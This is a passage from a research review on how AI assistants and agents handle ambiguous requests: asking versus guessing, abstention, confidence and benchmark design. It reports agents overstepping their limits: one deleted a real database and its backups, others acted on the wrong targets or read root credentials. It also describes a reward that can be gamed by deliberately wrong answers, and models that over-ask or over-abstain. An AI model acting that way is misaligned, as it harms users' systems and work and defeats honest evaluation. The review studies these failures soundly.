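Wang and colleagues conclude that models fail to use what they learn from the user in their answers. The set-up probably contributed to this failure. The simulated user could reply only "yes", "no" or "I don't know", and a typical question had about four plausible readings, so a model often needed at least two well-chosen clarifying questions to find the right one. A real user would probably reply with the intended meaning, such as "the whole company", instead of a yes or no.

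### Ambiguity in the world and ambiguity for a model

Anyone who reads "Who won?" can tell from the wording that something is missing, but other ambiguities are visible only to someone who knows the subject. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) separates these two kinds because they call for different questions. The assistant can only ask for more detail about the first kind, but it can offer specific interpretations of the second.

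Tang and colleagues base a method on the second kind. Their example is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?", which was Sterling Holloway in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 one. A model with information about only the 2016 cast can give only one answer.

They define world ambiguity as the number of different answers that are correct under some reading of the question. Model ambiguity is the number of those answers that the model can itself reliably give. The second number tells the assistant what to do:

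- with no answers, it abstains
- with one, it answers
- with two or more, it asks the user which reading they meant

The assistant doesn't have a list of correct answers, so it has to estimate the number. Tang and colleagues' method, CircleClar, does this by going from an answer to a clarified question and back:

1. The model lists every plausible answer to the original question, six times over, and the program merges the lists.
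2. For each answer, the model rewrites the question so that only this answer fits. Scarlett Johansson might give "Who voiced the snake in the 2016 film The Jungle Book?"
3. The model answers the rewritten question ten times.
4. The program keeps the answer if it is the most frequent reply and comes back at least six times out of ten.

An invented answer should fail at step 4, because the model can't find a question that reliably leads back to it. With four candidate answers, the procedure takes about 50 calls to the model, not counting the calls that group similar answers. That would be slow and costly for an everyday question.

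Tang and colleagues tested CircleClar on AmbigQA, on a corrected set of 100 questions and on ambiguous database requests. It recovered the model's answers best in seven of twelve combinations of model and test. On the corrected questions with GPT-5.4 mini, its F1 was 74%, compared with 59% when the model listed the plausible answers once. With the stronger GPT-5.5, the two methods scored 69% and 68%, and an older method adapted for the comparison scored 78%. The extra checking seems to help weaker models most, since they invent more answers.

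CircleClar was also the best at choosing between answering, asking and abstaining in most of the tests with factual questions. Stating the same rule in the prompt, without making the model work out its answers first, helped little. Most of the earlier methods in the comparison, which included INTENT-SIM, were close to chance at detecting whether a question was ambiguous for a particular model. However, the comparison somewhat favours CircleClar, because the researchers used a stricter version of the check in steps 3 and 4 to decide which answers a model really knew.

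The rule has a gap, because a model can recognise a reading of a question without knowing the answer under that reading. If the assistant knows how often the father's daughter can take paracetamol but not how often she can take her antibiotic, it has only one answer to his question about "it". Under the rule, it should then answer, even though he may mean the antibiotic. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their count leaves out such readings. An assistant that deals with medicines should count every reading it recognises, and if it can answer for only one medicine, it should at least name that medicine in its answer.

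CircleClar can't detect a confident mistake either, because a model that is consistently wrong about something will repeat the error every time. The cycle also wouldn't help if "fifteen" were misheard as "fifty", since every rewritten question would start from the wrong number.

### Does low confidence make a model abstain?

A model might have a usable sense of its own uncertainty and still not act on it. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tested this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), using 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers each. They first made each model choose an answer and calculated its confidence from the probabilities it gave the four options. Then they repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and warned the model that there might be no correct answer.

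GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions. Its earlier confidence predicted which questions it would decline about ten times more strongly than their difficulty did, and at a confidence of about 77% it was equally likely to answer or abstain. Abstaining raised its accuracy only from 64% on all the questions to 69% on those it answered. On at least 20% of all the questions, it abstained even though it had answered correctly when it had to answer.

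To test for cause and effect, the researchers changed the internal activity of an open model, Gemma 3 27B. They first compared its average activity on 25 questions where it strongly favored answering over abstaining with its average on 25 where it favored answering only slightly. The difference between the two averages gave them a pattern, which they added to or subtracted from the model's activity on 500 other questions.

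| Change to Gemma's activity | Abstained |
|---|---|
| Pattern subtracted (lower confidence) | 66.5% |
| None | 28.2% |
| Pattern added (higher confidence) | 7.0% |

This is good evidence that something inside the model controls abstention, but it is less certain that confidence does. The researchers chose the 50 questions by how much the model preferred answering to abstaining, so the pattern may partly represent "pick an answer" rather than confidence. Their statistical analysis attributes 67% of the effect to changes in confidence, but it uses the same preference to measure those changes.

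Even if confidence drives abstention, the model's confidence must also track whether its answers are right. Gemma's confidence had an AUROC of only 0.62. When the researchers lowered its confidence and it abstained on two-thirds of the questions, it answered only 59% of the rest correctly.

*Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) trains a simple classifier on a model's internal activity to tell ambiguous questions from clear ones, and finds strong signals of ambiguity in a small number of neurons. If such a signal is reliable, a developer could use it to make the model ask for clarification even when its reply shows no doubt.

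### Abstention follows the wording of the prompt

Developers can tell an assistant how sure it must be before it answers. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether small open models follow such an instruction. The prompt said that a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one earned 0, and abstaining earned points equal to the threshold. To maximize its expected score at a threshold of 0.75, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure, and it should abstain more as the threshold rises.

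Moon tried this with 500 questions on twelve versions of four models. Some prompts also included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows how often the models abstained on average.

| Prompt | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Scoring rule and the extra line | 93% | 91% | 92% |

Almost all of the change in abstention came from the extra line rather than the threshold. Without the line, raising the threshold even made the models abstain slightly less. Rewording the rule also had more effect than changing the threshold. Two paraphrases with the same 0.75 threshold produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%.

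Even when Moon showed the models an answer with a stated probability of being correct, such as 60%, they still barely took the threshold into account when deciding whether to give it. So their inability to judge their own answers wasn't the only cause.

Larger models respond more to instructions about how confident they must be to answer. Kumaran and colleagues found that GPT-4o abstained more as this threshold rose, but not by the right amount. When its confidence was 80%, it was already as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of about 46%. The same prompt had so little effect on Gemma that they generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. With that prompt, Gemma's abstentions depended on its confidence. If they had tested only the first prompt, they might have concluded that Gemma couldn't use its confidence to decide when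 to abstain.

A developer who tells an assistant to "decline if you are less than 90% sure" may therefore make it decline more often without making it decline the right requests. One alternative is to have the model rate its answer separately, convert the rating to a probability using questions with known answers, and let ordinary software apply the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, Moon's models answered 46% of the questions this way and got 71% of those right. With the extra line, they answered only 7% and got 82% of those right. But the conversion has to suit the questions. When Moon fitted it to one collection of questions and used it on another with a threshold of 0.75, the models could score worse than they would have by always abstaining.

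### How tests of asking can mislead

Luo and colleagues' ClarifyMT-Bench shows how much a test's design can affect its results. It contains 1,020 ambiguous requests, each of which continues in six ways depending on how a simulated user replies to a clarifying question: precisely, vaguely, off the point, with a contradiction, with a false statement, or by refusing to say more. At each turn, the model has to decide whether to ask or answer. It should answer if the user has replied precisely or refused to say more, and ask again otherwise.

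Luo and colleagues tested ten models and concluded that they ask too little, especially later in a conversation. The table shows how often four of them made the right decision, compared with a model that always asks.

| Model | First turn: should ask | After a vague reply: should ask | After a precise reply: should answer | After a refusal: should answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89% | 96% | 49% | 15% |
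| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 95% | 37% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 82% | 69% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87% | 37% | 97% | 73% |
| Always asks | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Every request in the first turn is ambiguous, so an assistant that asked about everything would get a perfect score there. The later columns show that over-asking is also common. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked again 63% of the time after the user had supplied the missing details, and Gemini nearly always kept asking after the user had told it to proceed. Only Qwen, the smallest of the four models, clearly fits the conclusion that models ask too little.

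The apparent decline over a conversation may also come largely from the scoring, which seems to count a conversation as right on the second turn only if the model was also right on the first. Scores would then fall even if the models' decisions got no worse. Llama 3.1 8B scored 53% on the first turn and 38% on the second. Averaged over the six kinds of user, it made the right decision 71% of the time on the second turn, and 53% of 71% is 38%. The same multiplication gives the second-turn scores of the other nine models to within about a point.

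The prompt also affects how often a model asks. Luo and colleagues told the models to begin each reply with either "The answer is" or "The clarifying question is". This reminds a model that it can ask, which ordinary users don't do. GPT-4.1 asked about 78% of the ambiguous requests in Luo and colleagues' test but only 0.3% of those in Su and Cardie's. The requests were different, but the prompt probably accounts for much of the gap. The forced choice also rules out some of the best replies, such as drafting a trip for the user who refuses to give details and stating what the model assumed about the budget.

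Simulated users make tests easy to run and repeat, but they aren't much like people. In ClarifyMT-Bench, the simulated user answers a question written in advance, so a model that asks a better question gets no better reply. One of the false statements places the Eiffel Tower in Kyoto, which is easier to catch than a wrong body weight. Luo and colleagues also built an assistant that raised the second-turn score of Llama 3.1 8B from 71% to 88%, partly by guessing which of the six kinds of user it was talking to. Real users don't fall into the same six kinds, so the gain may not carry over to them.

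Models often do the grading too. GPT-4.1 marked the clarifying questions in ClarifyMT-Bench by how closely they matched a reference question. If a user wants help with a report and the reference question is about the report's purpose, a sensible question about its length would get a low mark. GPT-4.1's marks correlated with people's marks at 0.66, which is strong enough to be useful for comparing models but too weak to settle small differences between them.

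Su and Cardie's grader, GPT-5 nano, gave inconsistent labels. It labeled 99.5% of GPT-4.1's replies to clear questions as containing an answer and none as containing a question or refusal, yet it labeled only 93.4% as containing just an answer. This six-point gap is larger than any rate of asking in the study. The study also has no category for stated assumptions. A reply such as "In the 1982 film, Aileen Quinn played Annie" would count as a plain answer, so a low rate of asking doesn't prove that a model guessed without saying so.

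Whoever writes a test has to decide which reading the user meant. Most tests of financial questions accept one answer, often the most obvious one, so a model can get credit for a lucky guess. Wang and colleagues graded the same GPT-4o answers twice. The model got 37% right when they counted the obvious reading as correct, but only 12% when they counted the one the user was supposed to mean.

Their own test errs in the other direction, because they removed questions whose intended reading a model could easily guess. When people saw only the question and the relevant passage, they chose the obvious reading 66% of the time. If real users mean the obvious reading about that often, guessing would work far better in practice than in this test.

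## What questions and wrong guesses cost

The disagreement over whether assistants should ask or guess is mainly about which is worse, an unnecessary question or a wrong guess. The two are hard to compare because researchers measure them in different settings. Most studies of wrong guesses use tests where either nobody can answer the assistant's questions or a program plays the user. The best studies of questions involve real people, but mostly in chat, where a wrong guess leads to a bad answer rather than, for example, deleted files.

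### Agents that act on the wrong thing

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, gave coding agents vague requests for operations work, such as deleting an old branch of a program or silencing an alarm. Mistakes in this work can affect many people. The paper describes an incident in which an agent was reportedly working on a test copy of a system at the company PocketOS when it deleted the real database and its backups, disrupting the car-rental firms that relied on them.

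The test has 69 tasks, each with 32 versions of the request. The versions differ in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify the target and whether a mistake would affect a shared system. Ji and colleagues tested five combinations of a model and a harness, which is the program that carries out a model's commands and returns the results. The agents didn't need permission for any step, and no user was there to reply.

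A program compared the system before and after each run to find two kinds of overstepping. An agent acted on the wrong target if it changed something other than what the user meant, such as a colleague's branch. It exceeded the scope if it did more than the task required, for example by using an unnecessarily destructive command on the right branch. Agents overstepped in at least one of these ways in 56% to 68% of the runs where they acted, depending on the combination.

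The vagueness of the target mattered most. The last three columns of the table cover only the runs in which the agent acted.

| How the request identifies the target | Agent acted | Did only what the user wanted | Wrong target | Exceeded the scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By a full, unique name | 71% | 68% | 10% | 31% |
| By a vague phrase such as "the old one" | 60% | 9% | 75% | 87% |

Agents acted only a little less often when the target was vague, and when they did act on a vague target, they usually got it wrong. They were almost as likely to act when a mistake would affect a shared system (64%) as when it would not (66%). They should have asked sooner when a wrong guess would cause a larger loss, according to the expected-loss formula.

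The agents exceeded the scope most often on controls that many services share. They did so in 60% of runs on deployment and traffic control and 77% on infrastructure, compared with 14% to 38% in the other seven areas. A change to a shared control can affect every service that depends on it, even if the user mentioned only one.

Vague requests don't explain all of this, since agents exceeded the scope in 31% of the runs where they acted on a fully named target. Each task also has only one approved action, so the scoring may count a defensible alternative as a mistake.

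### The same model in two harnesses

How often an agent asks depends partly on its harness. Ji and colleagues ran the model Codex-5.1-mini in OpenAI's Codex harness and in another called OpenCode. The table shows each outcome's share of all runs.

| Result | Codex | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| Asked the user a question | 31.8% | 10.5% |
| Stopped after a plan, analysis or dry run | 18.6% | 25.7% |
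| Did only what the user wanted | 15.5% | 25.3% |
| Overstepped | 32.6% | 32.2% |

Ji and colleagues suspect that the Codex harness makes asking easier, perhaps by giving the model a separate tool for it, and they recommend harnesses with such a tool. Their figures only partly support this, because the model asked three times as often in Codex but overstepped just as often. The extra questions seem to have replaced correct actions and dry runs, not mistakes. A real user's answers might have led to correct actions in some of the runs where the agent asked, but they couldn't have prevented mistakes in runs where it never asked.

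### Missing goals and missing rules

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) tested which missing information does the most harm. It took 48 computer tasks and blurred or removed either the goal, the context (such as which data to use) or the constraints (such as which files the agent mustn't open). The study ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in four harnesses, for 20,160 runs in total.

Nobody answered the agents' questions in this test either. To estimate how much answers would have helped, the researchers took each run in which an agent asked a question and replaced its result with the average for the same model and harness on the complete task.

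| Information | Finished the task | Finished it within the rules | Asked a question | Finished within the rules if the user had answered (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 76.5% | – | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 29.1% |
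| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 36.8% |
| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |

When the instructions left out the goal, agents usually failed to finish, which a user would notice. Agents missing only the constraints finished as often as those with complete instructions, but broke a rule every time. For example, an agent asked to create a storage area read root credentials, which give full control of an account, in all three runs without the rule, but not when it had complete instructions.

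An agent can be at fault for breaking a rule that nobody told it about. A careful employee who had to create a storage area wouldn't open the root credentials, even if nobody had forbidden it. Still, the 0% partly reflects the design of the test, which removes a rule and then checks whether the agent followed it.

The agents asked most often about missing goals and least often about missing constraints, presumably because they could continue without knowing a constraint but not without a goal. The estimated benefit of asking is small for missing constraints because the agents asked in only one in 20 of those runs. When they did ask, they would succeed an estimated 65% or so of the time. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that any answer would supply all the missing information, including things the agent hadn't asked about.

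Guessing also took more computing. When the context was unclear, agents used about 174,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per run, compared with 107,000 when they had complete instructions. Huang and colleagues think the agents may have used the extra tokens to find and compare possible data sources, work that one answer from the user could have made unnecessary.

### Reports that answer a different question

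An agent that searches and writes reports is less likely to destroy anything, but users may have to read a long report before they discover that the agent guessed wrong. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* measured this by removing details from research questions. The kinds of detail removed were based on requests that three junior researchers had to rewrite while using such an agent for two weeks. The first versions of those requests most often lacked the question's scope, such as a period or group of people, followed by precise technical terms and preferences about the answer.

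Removing all details of these kinds from a question lowered the quality of the reports by 26% to 65%, depending on the agent and the set of questions. The cited sources still supported the claims about as often as before, so a user who checked the citations wouldn't have noticed the problem. One question was about treating bleeding after tonsil surgery with nebulised tranexamic acid. Without the mention of tonsil surgery, the report was mostly about bleeding from the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

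Real requests usually leave out less than this. Only 21% of the junior researchers' requests lacked more than one kind of detail, and scores fell less when only one kind was missing. Removing only the scope lowered GPT-5.4's score from 0.61 to 0.47 on one set of questions and from 0.52 to 0.49 on another.

The table shows how the agents responded when all the details were missing. The ranges cover three sets of questions.

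| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
| DR Tulu | 0.2–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% |

In three of the four conditions, reports with a stated assumption lost more quality than those that showed no awareness of a gap. The stated assumptions may not have caused this loss. The researchers suggest that the agents may have stated assumptions mostly when the request was hardest to interpret. The test also had no user who could read the assumption and correct it, so it left out the main benefit of stating one.

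### Questions with pictures

Chat assistants also lose accuracy when users leave things out. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2026) collected 653 real questions with pictures from Korean online communities. Many were as brief as "How do I remove this?", which one person asked about a fitting left on the ceiling. A model rewrote each question to include the missing context, and people checked the rewrites.

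Rewriting the questions to make them clearer raised the scores of six models by 8 to 22 points. GPT-5 rose from 48.0% to 57.6%, and the much smaller GPT-5 Nano rose from 21.2% to 43.0%. With web search, GPT-5 scored about 55.6% on the original questions, still below its score on the rewritten ones without search.

A clarifying question would probably recover less than this, because users can't always supply the missing detail. A user who asks about three baby dragons can say which game he is playing, but someone who asks what a worm-like sea creature is can't name it. The rewritten questions also described what was in the picture, which the model could in principle have identified from the image, and this may be why the smallest model gained the most.

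### One message or several

In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) removed details from short programming tasks or made their wording vague, then had a script answer the agents' questions, which made it easy to count how many exchanges an agent needed. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, solved 9% of the ambiguous tasks and 89% once it had the missing information. The gap is large partly because each task has strict tests, and a program based on a slightly different reading will fail them.

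GPT-5-Coder obtained 95% of the missing details, each after 1.5 turns on average. Qwen2.5-Coder obtained 64%, each after 2.4 turns. GPT-5-Coder tended to put all its questions in one message, whereas Qwen2.5-Coder might send a question about the expected data type and only send one about the sorting order after getting an answer.

An agent can also keep the number of turns low by giving up early. The coding tool Aider, running GPT-5, averaged 1.6 turns but obtained only 40% of the details. The number of turns is an imperfect measure of the user's effort, since a message with six questions counts as one turn. The small model that Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained did about as well as GPT-5 while asking fewer questions.

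### What people tell a medical chatbot

Real users answer less reliably than scripted ones. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked them to decide what might be wrong and how urgently to seek help. The 2024 experiment used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are now old models.

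When the models received the full description, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, worse than a control group who mostly searched the web or relied on what they knew.

Incomplete messages were part of the problem. The researchers read 30 of the conversations, and in 16 the user's first message left out some of the necessary information. In 7 of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked.

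But better questions could have solved only part of the problem, because the models still mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations. So the success rate fell by about 26 points because of what happened before or during the model's reply, and by at least another 34 because users didn't adopt the right suggestion. The models offered an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, and only about a third were correct. Covering several possibilities works for the father's question about "it" because he knows which medicine he meant, but it works less well when the user has to choose between diagnoses.

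Bean and colleagues then repeated the experiment with language models playing the patients. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Their scores on each medical problem were also unrelated to real people's scores. Tests with simulated users, such as ClarEval, may therefore overstate how much a question would help in practice.

### How people react to being asked

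People often welcome questions about their own health. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) first interviewed ten people as they tried an assistant that had to ask four to ten questions before answering. Participants valued the questions even though they had to wait several turns for an answer.

The researchers, who work at Google, then trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to ask more questions. In a blinded experiment, 130 people discussed their own health questions with both this version and the ordinary one. They preferred the version that asked more questions and rated it more helpful, better tailored to them and more efficient.

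However, that assistant also showed its best answer so far in a separate column beside its questions. Users could read something useful immediately, so the experiment doesn't show that they would rather wait. The design seems promising for underspecified requests because it gives users an early answer and a chance to improve it. The ratings measure what people thought of the answers, not whether the answers were right.

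In Zheng and colleagues' experiment with everyday decisions, people who had answered questions liked the recommendations more but accepted more of the mistakes that the researchers had planted in them. They were most likely to miss a mistake in the part of a recommendation that they had been asked about. For example, an assistant might ask whether a user wants to install a smart lock himself or have someone install it. He asks for an installer, and the assistant recommends one who can't meet his one-week deadline. Because the assistant followed his answer, he may assume that it also met his other requirements.

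Users also tend to prefer a wrong answer to none. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were most satisfied with genuine answers, less with invented ones and least with refusals, though an explanation made refusals more satisfying. A developer who judges an assistant only by users' ratings may therefore encourage it to guess when it should decline.

None of this shows how many people give up when an assistant asks a question. Zheng and colleagues paid their participants to finish, and Sayres and colleagues told theirs to spend at least three minutes with each assistant. Someone who wants a quick answer on a phone may close the app. To measure this, a company would have to ask a random share of its ordinary users a question, answer the others immediately, and compare how many in each group got what they came for.

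### How often Claude Code asks

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on real use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between late 2025 and early 2026. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to the software company Cosmic, Claude asked in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, and users interrupted it in 7.1%.

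Only some of these stops were about unclear requests. The table shows the most common reasons, as classified by Claude.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply technical details or correct Claude | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
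| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change what they wanted | 5% |

Almost a third of the interruptions were to supply context or correct Claude, and an earlier question might have prevented some of them. But the data can't show whether Claude's own questions were necessary. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments.

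Experienced users seem to prefer correcting the agent to approving each step. New users let Claude work without approval in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. This supports letting an agent guess while someone watches, at least in programming, where people can test the result. Guessing works less well when the user is away and can't correct the agent.

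OpenAI may be right to worry that people will confirm everything out of habit. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure showing that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests, though many of those actions were probably fine.

An agent could ask much less often if it saved its questions for actions that nobody can undo. In a separate sample of about a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Asking only before those actions wouldn't catch every serious mistake, because a reversible change still does damage if nobody notices it.

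The agent would also have to recognise which actions are dangerous, but the agents that Ji and colleagues tested hardly changed their behaviour when the stakes rose. The researchers therefore suggest that the operating system itself block high-risk commands, such as mass deletions, until a person confirms them. This would work even when the model detects no ambiguity in the request.

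## Can a model be trained to judge its own understanding?

Models often recognise that a request is ambiguous but answer it without asking for clarification. One likely reason is that the usual training and testing methods reward an answer more than a question or an admission of doubt. Several research groups, working mostly with small open models, have tried to fix this by changing what training rewards.

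### Why training favours guessing

Part of the problem is how raters judge the pairs of answers that developers train models on. Suppose a father asks when his daughter can have "it" again, and a rater compares a time for the next dose with the question "Do you mean the paracetamol or the antibiotic?" The rater has to choose before the father can reply, so giving a time looks more helpful than delaying the answer with a question. The rater, who isn't the father, may also not notice that the time could be for the wrong medicine. This would explain why the rejected answers that Shaikh and colleagues examined contained questions more often than the preferred ones.

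Right-or-wrong grading has a similar effect. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students who guess in exams because a blank earns nothing. If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know" or a clarifying question. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined used this kind of grading.

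Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. On the remaining 30, one model says it doesn't know, while the other guesses and gets 6 right.

| Points for a wrong answer | Model that admits it doesn't know | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 76 |
| −1 | 70 | 52 |
| −3 | 70 | 4 |

Kalai and colleagues propose putting a confidence target, *t*, in a test's instructions. A model should answer only if it is more than *t* sure, because a correct answer earns 1 point, a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, and "I don't know" scores 0. With a target of 75%, the penalty is 3 points (the paper misprints it as 2). If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*.

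They want the most widely used tests to adopt this scoring, since a model that does well on a separate test of honesty would still score lower than a model that guesses on all the others. They made a similar argument in the *Nature* paper *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). OpenAI's summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, adds that invented answers are not inevitable, because a model can abstain.

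Stating a target doesn't ensure that a model will follow it. The small models that Moon tested hardly changed how often they abstained when the threshold rose. The training reward probably has to change as well.

### Rewarding the whole conversation

The benefit of a clarifying question appears only after the user answers it, so one remedy is to continue the conversation before scoring the reply. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2025) do this in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*. As M R and colleagues describe it, the method has four steps:

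1. Start with an ambiguous question and several possible clarifying questions.
2. Simulate users who each have a different interpretation in mind, and have them answer the clarifying questions.
3. Check how well each answer helps the model recover what that user meant.
4. Train the model to prefer the clarifying question that helps most.

For the father's message, one simulated father would mean the paracetamol and another the antibiotic. If the assistant asks which medicine he means, it can give each father the right time. Asking how old the daughter is wouldn't help, because both fathers would give the same reply and the assistant would still have to guess. A reply that assumed he meant the paracetamol, scored the same way, would satisfy only one of them.

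*CollabLLM* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to longer exchanges. The model writes a reply, and a program continues the conversation with a simulated user. The reward depends on how well the task went and how efficient and engaging the conversation was. Suppose a father wants a note for his daughter's nursery. A complete draft may look better at first than a question about her medicine, but it will score worse if he has to correct it twice. Wu and colleagues also tested the method with real users on open-ended writing.

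The reward for efficiency should discourage needless questions, since each one makes the conversation longer. The reward for engagement could have the opposite effect, because a user who has to answer many questions may look engaged. Both methods also depend on simulated users behaving like real ones, but in the medical experiment by Bean and colleagues, simulated patients did much better with the same chatbots than people did.

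A good result after a question also doesn't prove that the question helped, because the assistant might have done just as well without it.

### Rewarding questions that help

M R and colleagues use reinforcement learning to reward a model for the information its questions recover. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. In their test with hidden details of photographs, the reward is the share of those details that the model includes in its final description.

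The model attempts each request 32 times, and the program subtracts the average score from each attempt's score. If the model correctly guesses in every attempt that the sky over a beach is blue, that easy guess raises all the scores equally and has no effect on training. If only some attempts include a question that reveals a red umbrella, those attempts score above average, and the model learns to ask such questions.

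With one question per hidden detail, the untrained model recovered 28% of the details, about 50 percentage points fewer than the trained model. The researchers used only the 290 descriptions they had set aside for training, and needed no recorded conversations with people.

But the model didn't learn when to stop. During training it always had to ask a set number of questions, so it never practised making that decision. When the trained models could choose how many to ask, they asked fewer, and the share of details they recovered fell by 7 to 13 percentage points. Training with simulated users who lost patience didn't help either. With impatient users, the model trained this way recovered 66% of the details, while the model trained with patient users recovered 69%.

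In the experiment with real people, the trained assistant also cut the time per picture from about 534 seconds to 440. But the questions and answers together grew from 195 words to 267, so counting questions alone overstates the effort saved.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues wanted to train a model to ask about faults in software. Running a coding agent after every set of questions would have taken too much computing, so they scored the questions directly. Their method, CLARITI, makes four checks in order.

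| Check | A question that would fail |
|---|---|
| The report doesn't already give the answer | "What exit code does the build return?", when the report says it is 1 |
| The question fits this report and doesn't repeat another | The same broad question about software versions for every report |
| The user can answer it | "What is the internal execution order of the middleware stack?" |
| The answer is likely to help | A question about a linked document when the error message is missing |

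If a set of questions fails a check, it gets no reward and the program skips the remaining checks. Otherwise, the reward is the average of the four scores. This order keeps the model from scoring well by asking questions that the report already answers, since a user can always answer those. For the last check, the researchers measured how strongly different kinds of information were associated with successful repairs in 700 incomplete reports, and information about the error had the strongest association.

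The trained model asked about 40% fewer questions than GPT-5 and led to only three more repairs across 250 reports, so its main advantage is that it asks less. It directed 26% of its questions at the error, compared with 10% for GPT-5. In one case, GPT-5 asked only questions the user couldn't answer, while the trained model asked none.

After training on example questions without the four checks, the agent fixed 24.2% of the faults, hardly more than with no questions. It fixed 36.8% with all four checks and 32.0% without the check for helpful answers. Even with all four checks, the trained model scored only 0.37 for answerable questions, about the same as GPT-5, though real users might be able to answer more of them.

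CLEAT comes closest to measuring whether a question made a difference, because it compares the same conversation with and without the question. Huang and colleagues use these comparisons to train both the agent and the controller, a small model that predicts a question's value.

The controller and the agent have to learn together because the value of a question changes as the agent improves. Suppose an agent books the right flight 60% of the time, but 80% if it first asks when the user must arrive, so asking adds 20 percentage points. If the agent later learns to find the deadline in the user's calendar, it may reach 80% without asking, and the question becomes unnecessary. When the researchers stopped updating the controller partway through, average scores fell by 1 to 7 points.

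CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten of the researchers' test settings, and it outscored CollabLLM on all six measures where they compared the two. The agent kept most of its improvement without the controller. On travel planning it scored 59%, about 4 points less than with the controller, while the best alternative scored 50%.

One comparison by Huang and colleagues gives a reason not to reward questions just for being informative. They chose which questions the agent practised using a measure of how much each answer would reveal about the user's goal, instead of the question's predicted value. On tests about airlines and telecoms, the agent did worse than when nothing guided the choice. They suggest that informative questions may have used up turns the agent needed for the task.

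On requests with missing information, the agent answered 48% correctly but still settled every missing point in only 35%. For some of its correct answers, it must therefore have guessed luckily or missed only details that didn't matter.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model could also be trained to estimate how likely it is to be right, with a separate rule for when to ask or decline. The training reward would need to be highest when the estimate matches the model's actual chance of being right.

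The Brier score does this. It is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right:

| Stated confidence | Score if right | Score if wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | **0.21** |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

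If the true chance is *p* and the model's stated confidence is *q*, the average score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The first term doesn't depend on *q*, and the second is zero only if *q* = *p*.

However, a model rewarded only by its Brier score can get a perfect score by giving wrong answers on purpose. If it answers every question "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, it is always wrong and always predicts that it will be, so its score is a perfect 0. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) prevents this by giving 1 point for a right answer and subtracting the Brier score. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states *p* as its confidence, it earns *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² on average. This rises with *p*, so the model does best if it gives the answer most likely to be right and states its true confidence.

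The small model Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 20,000 questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. Two-thirds of the questions were missing one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer them. The table also shows how the trained models did on six other collections of questions.

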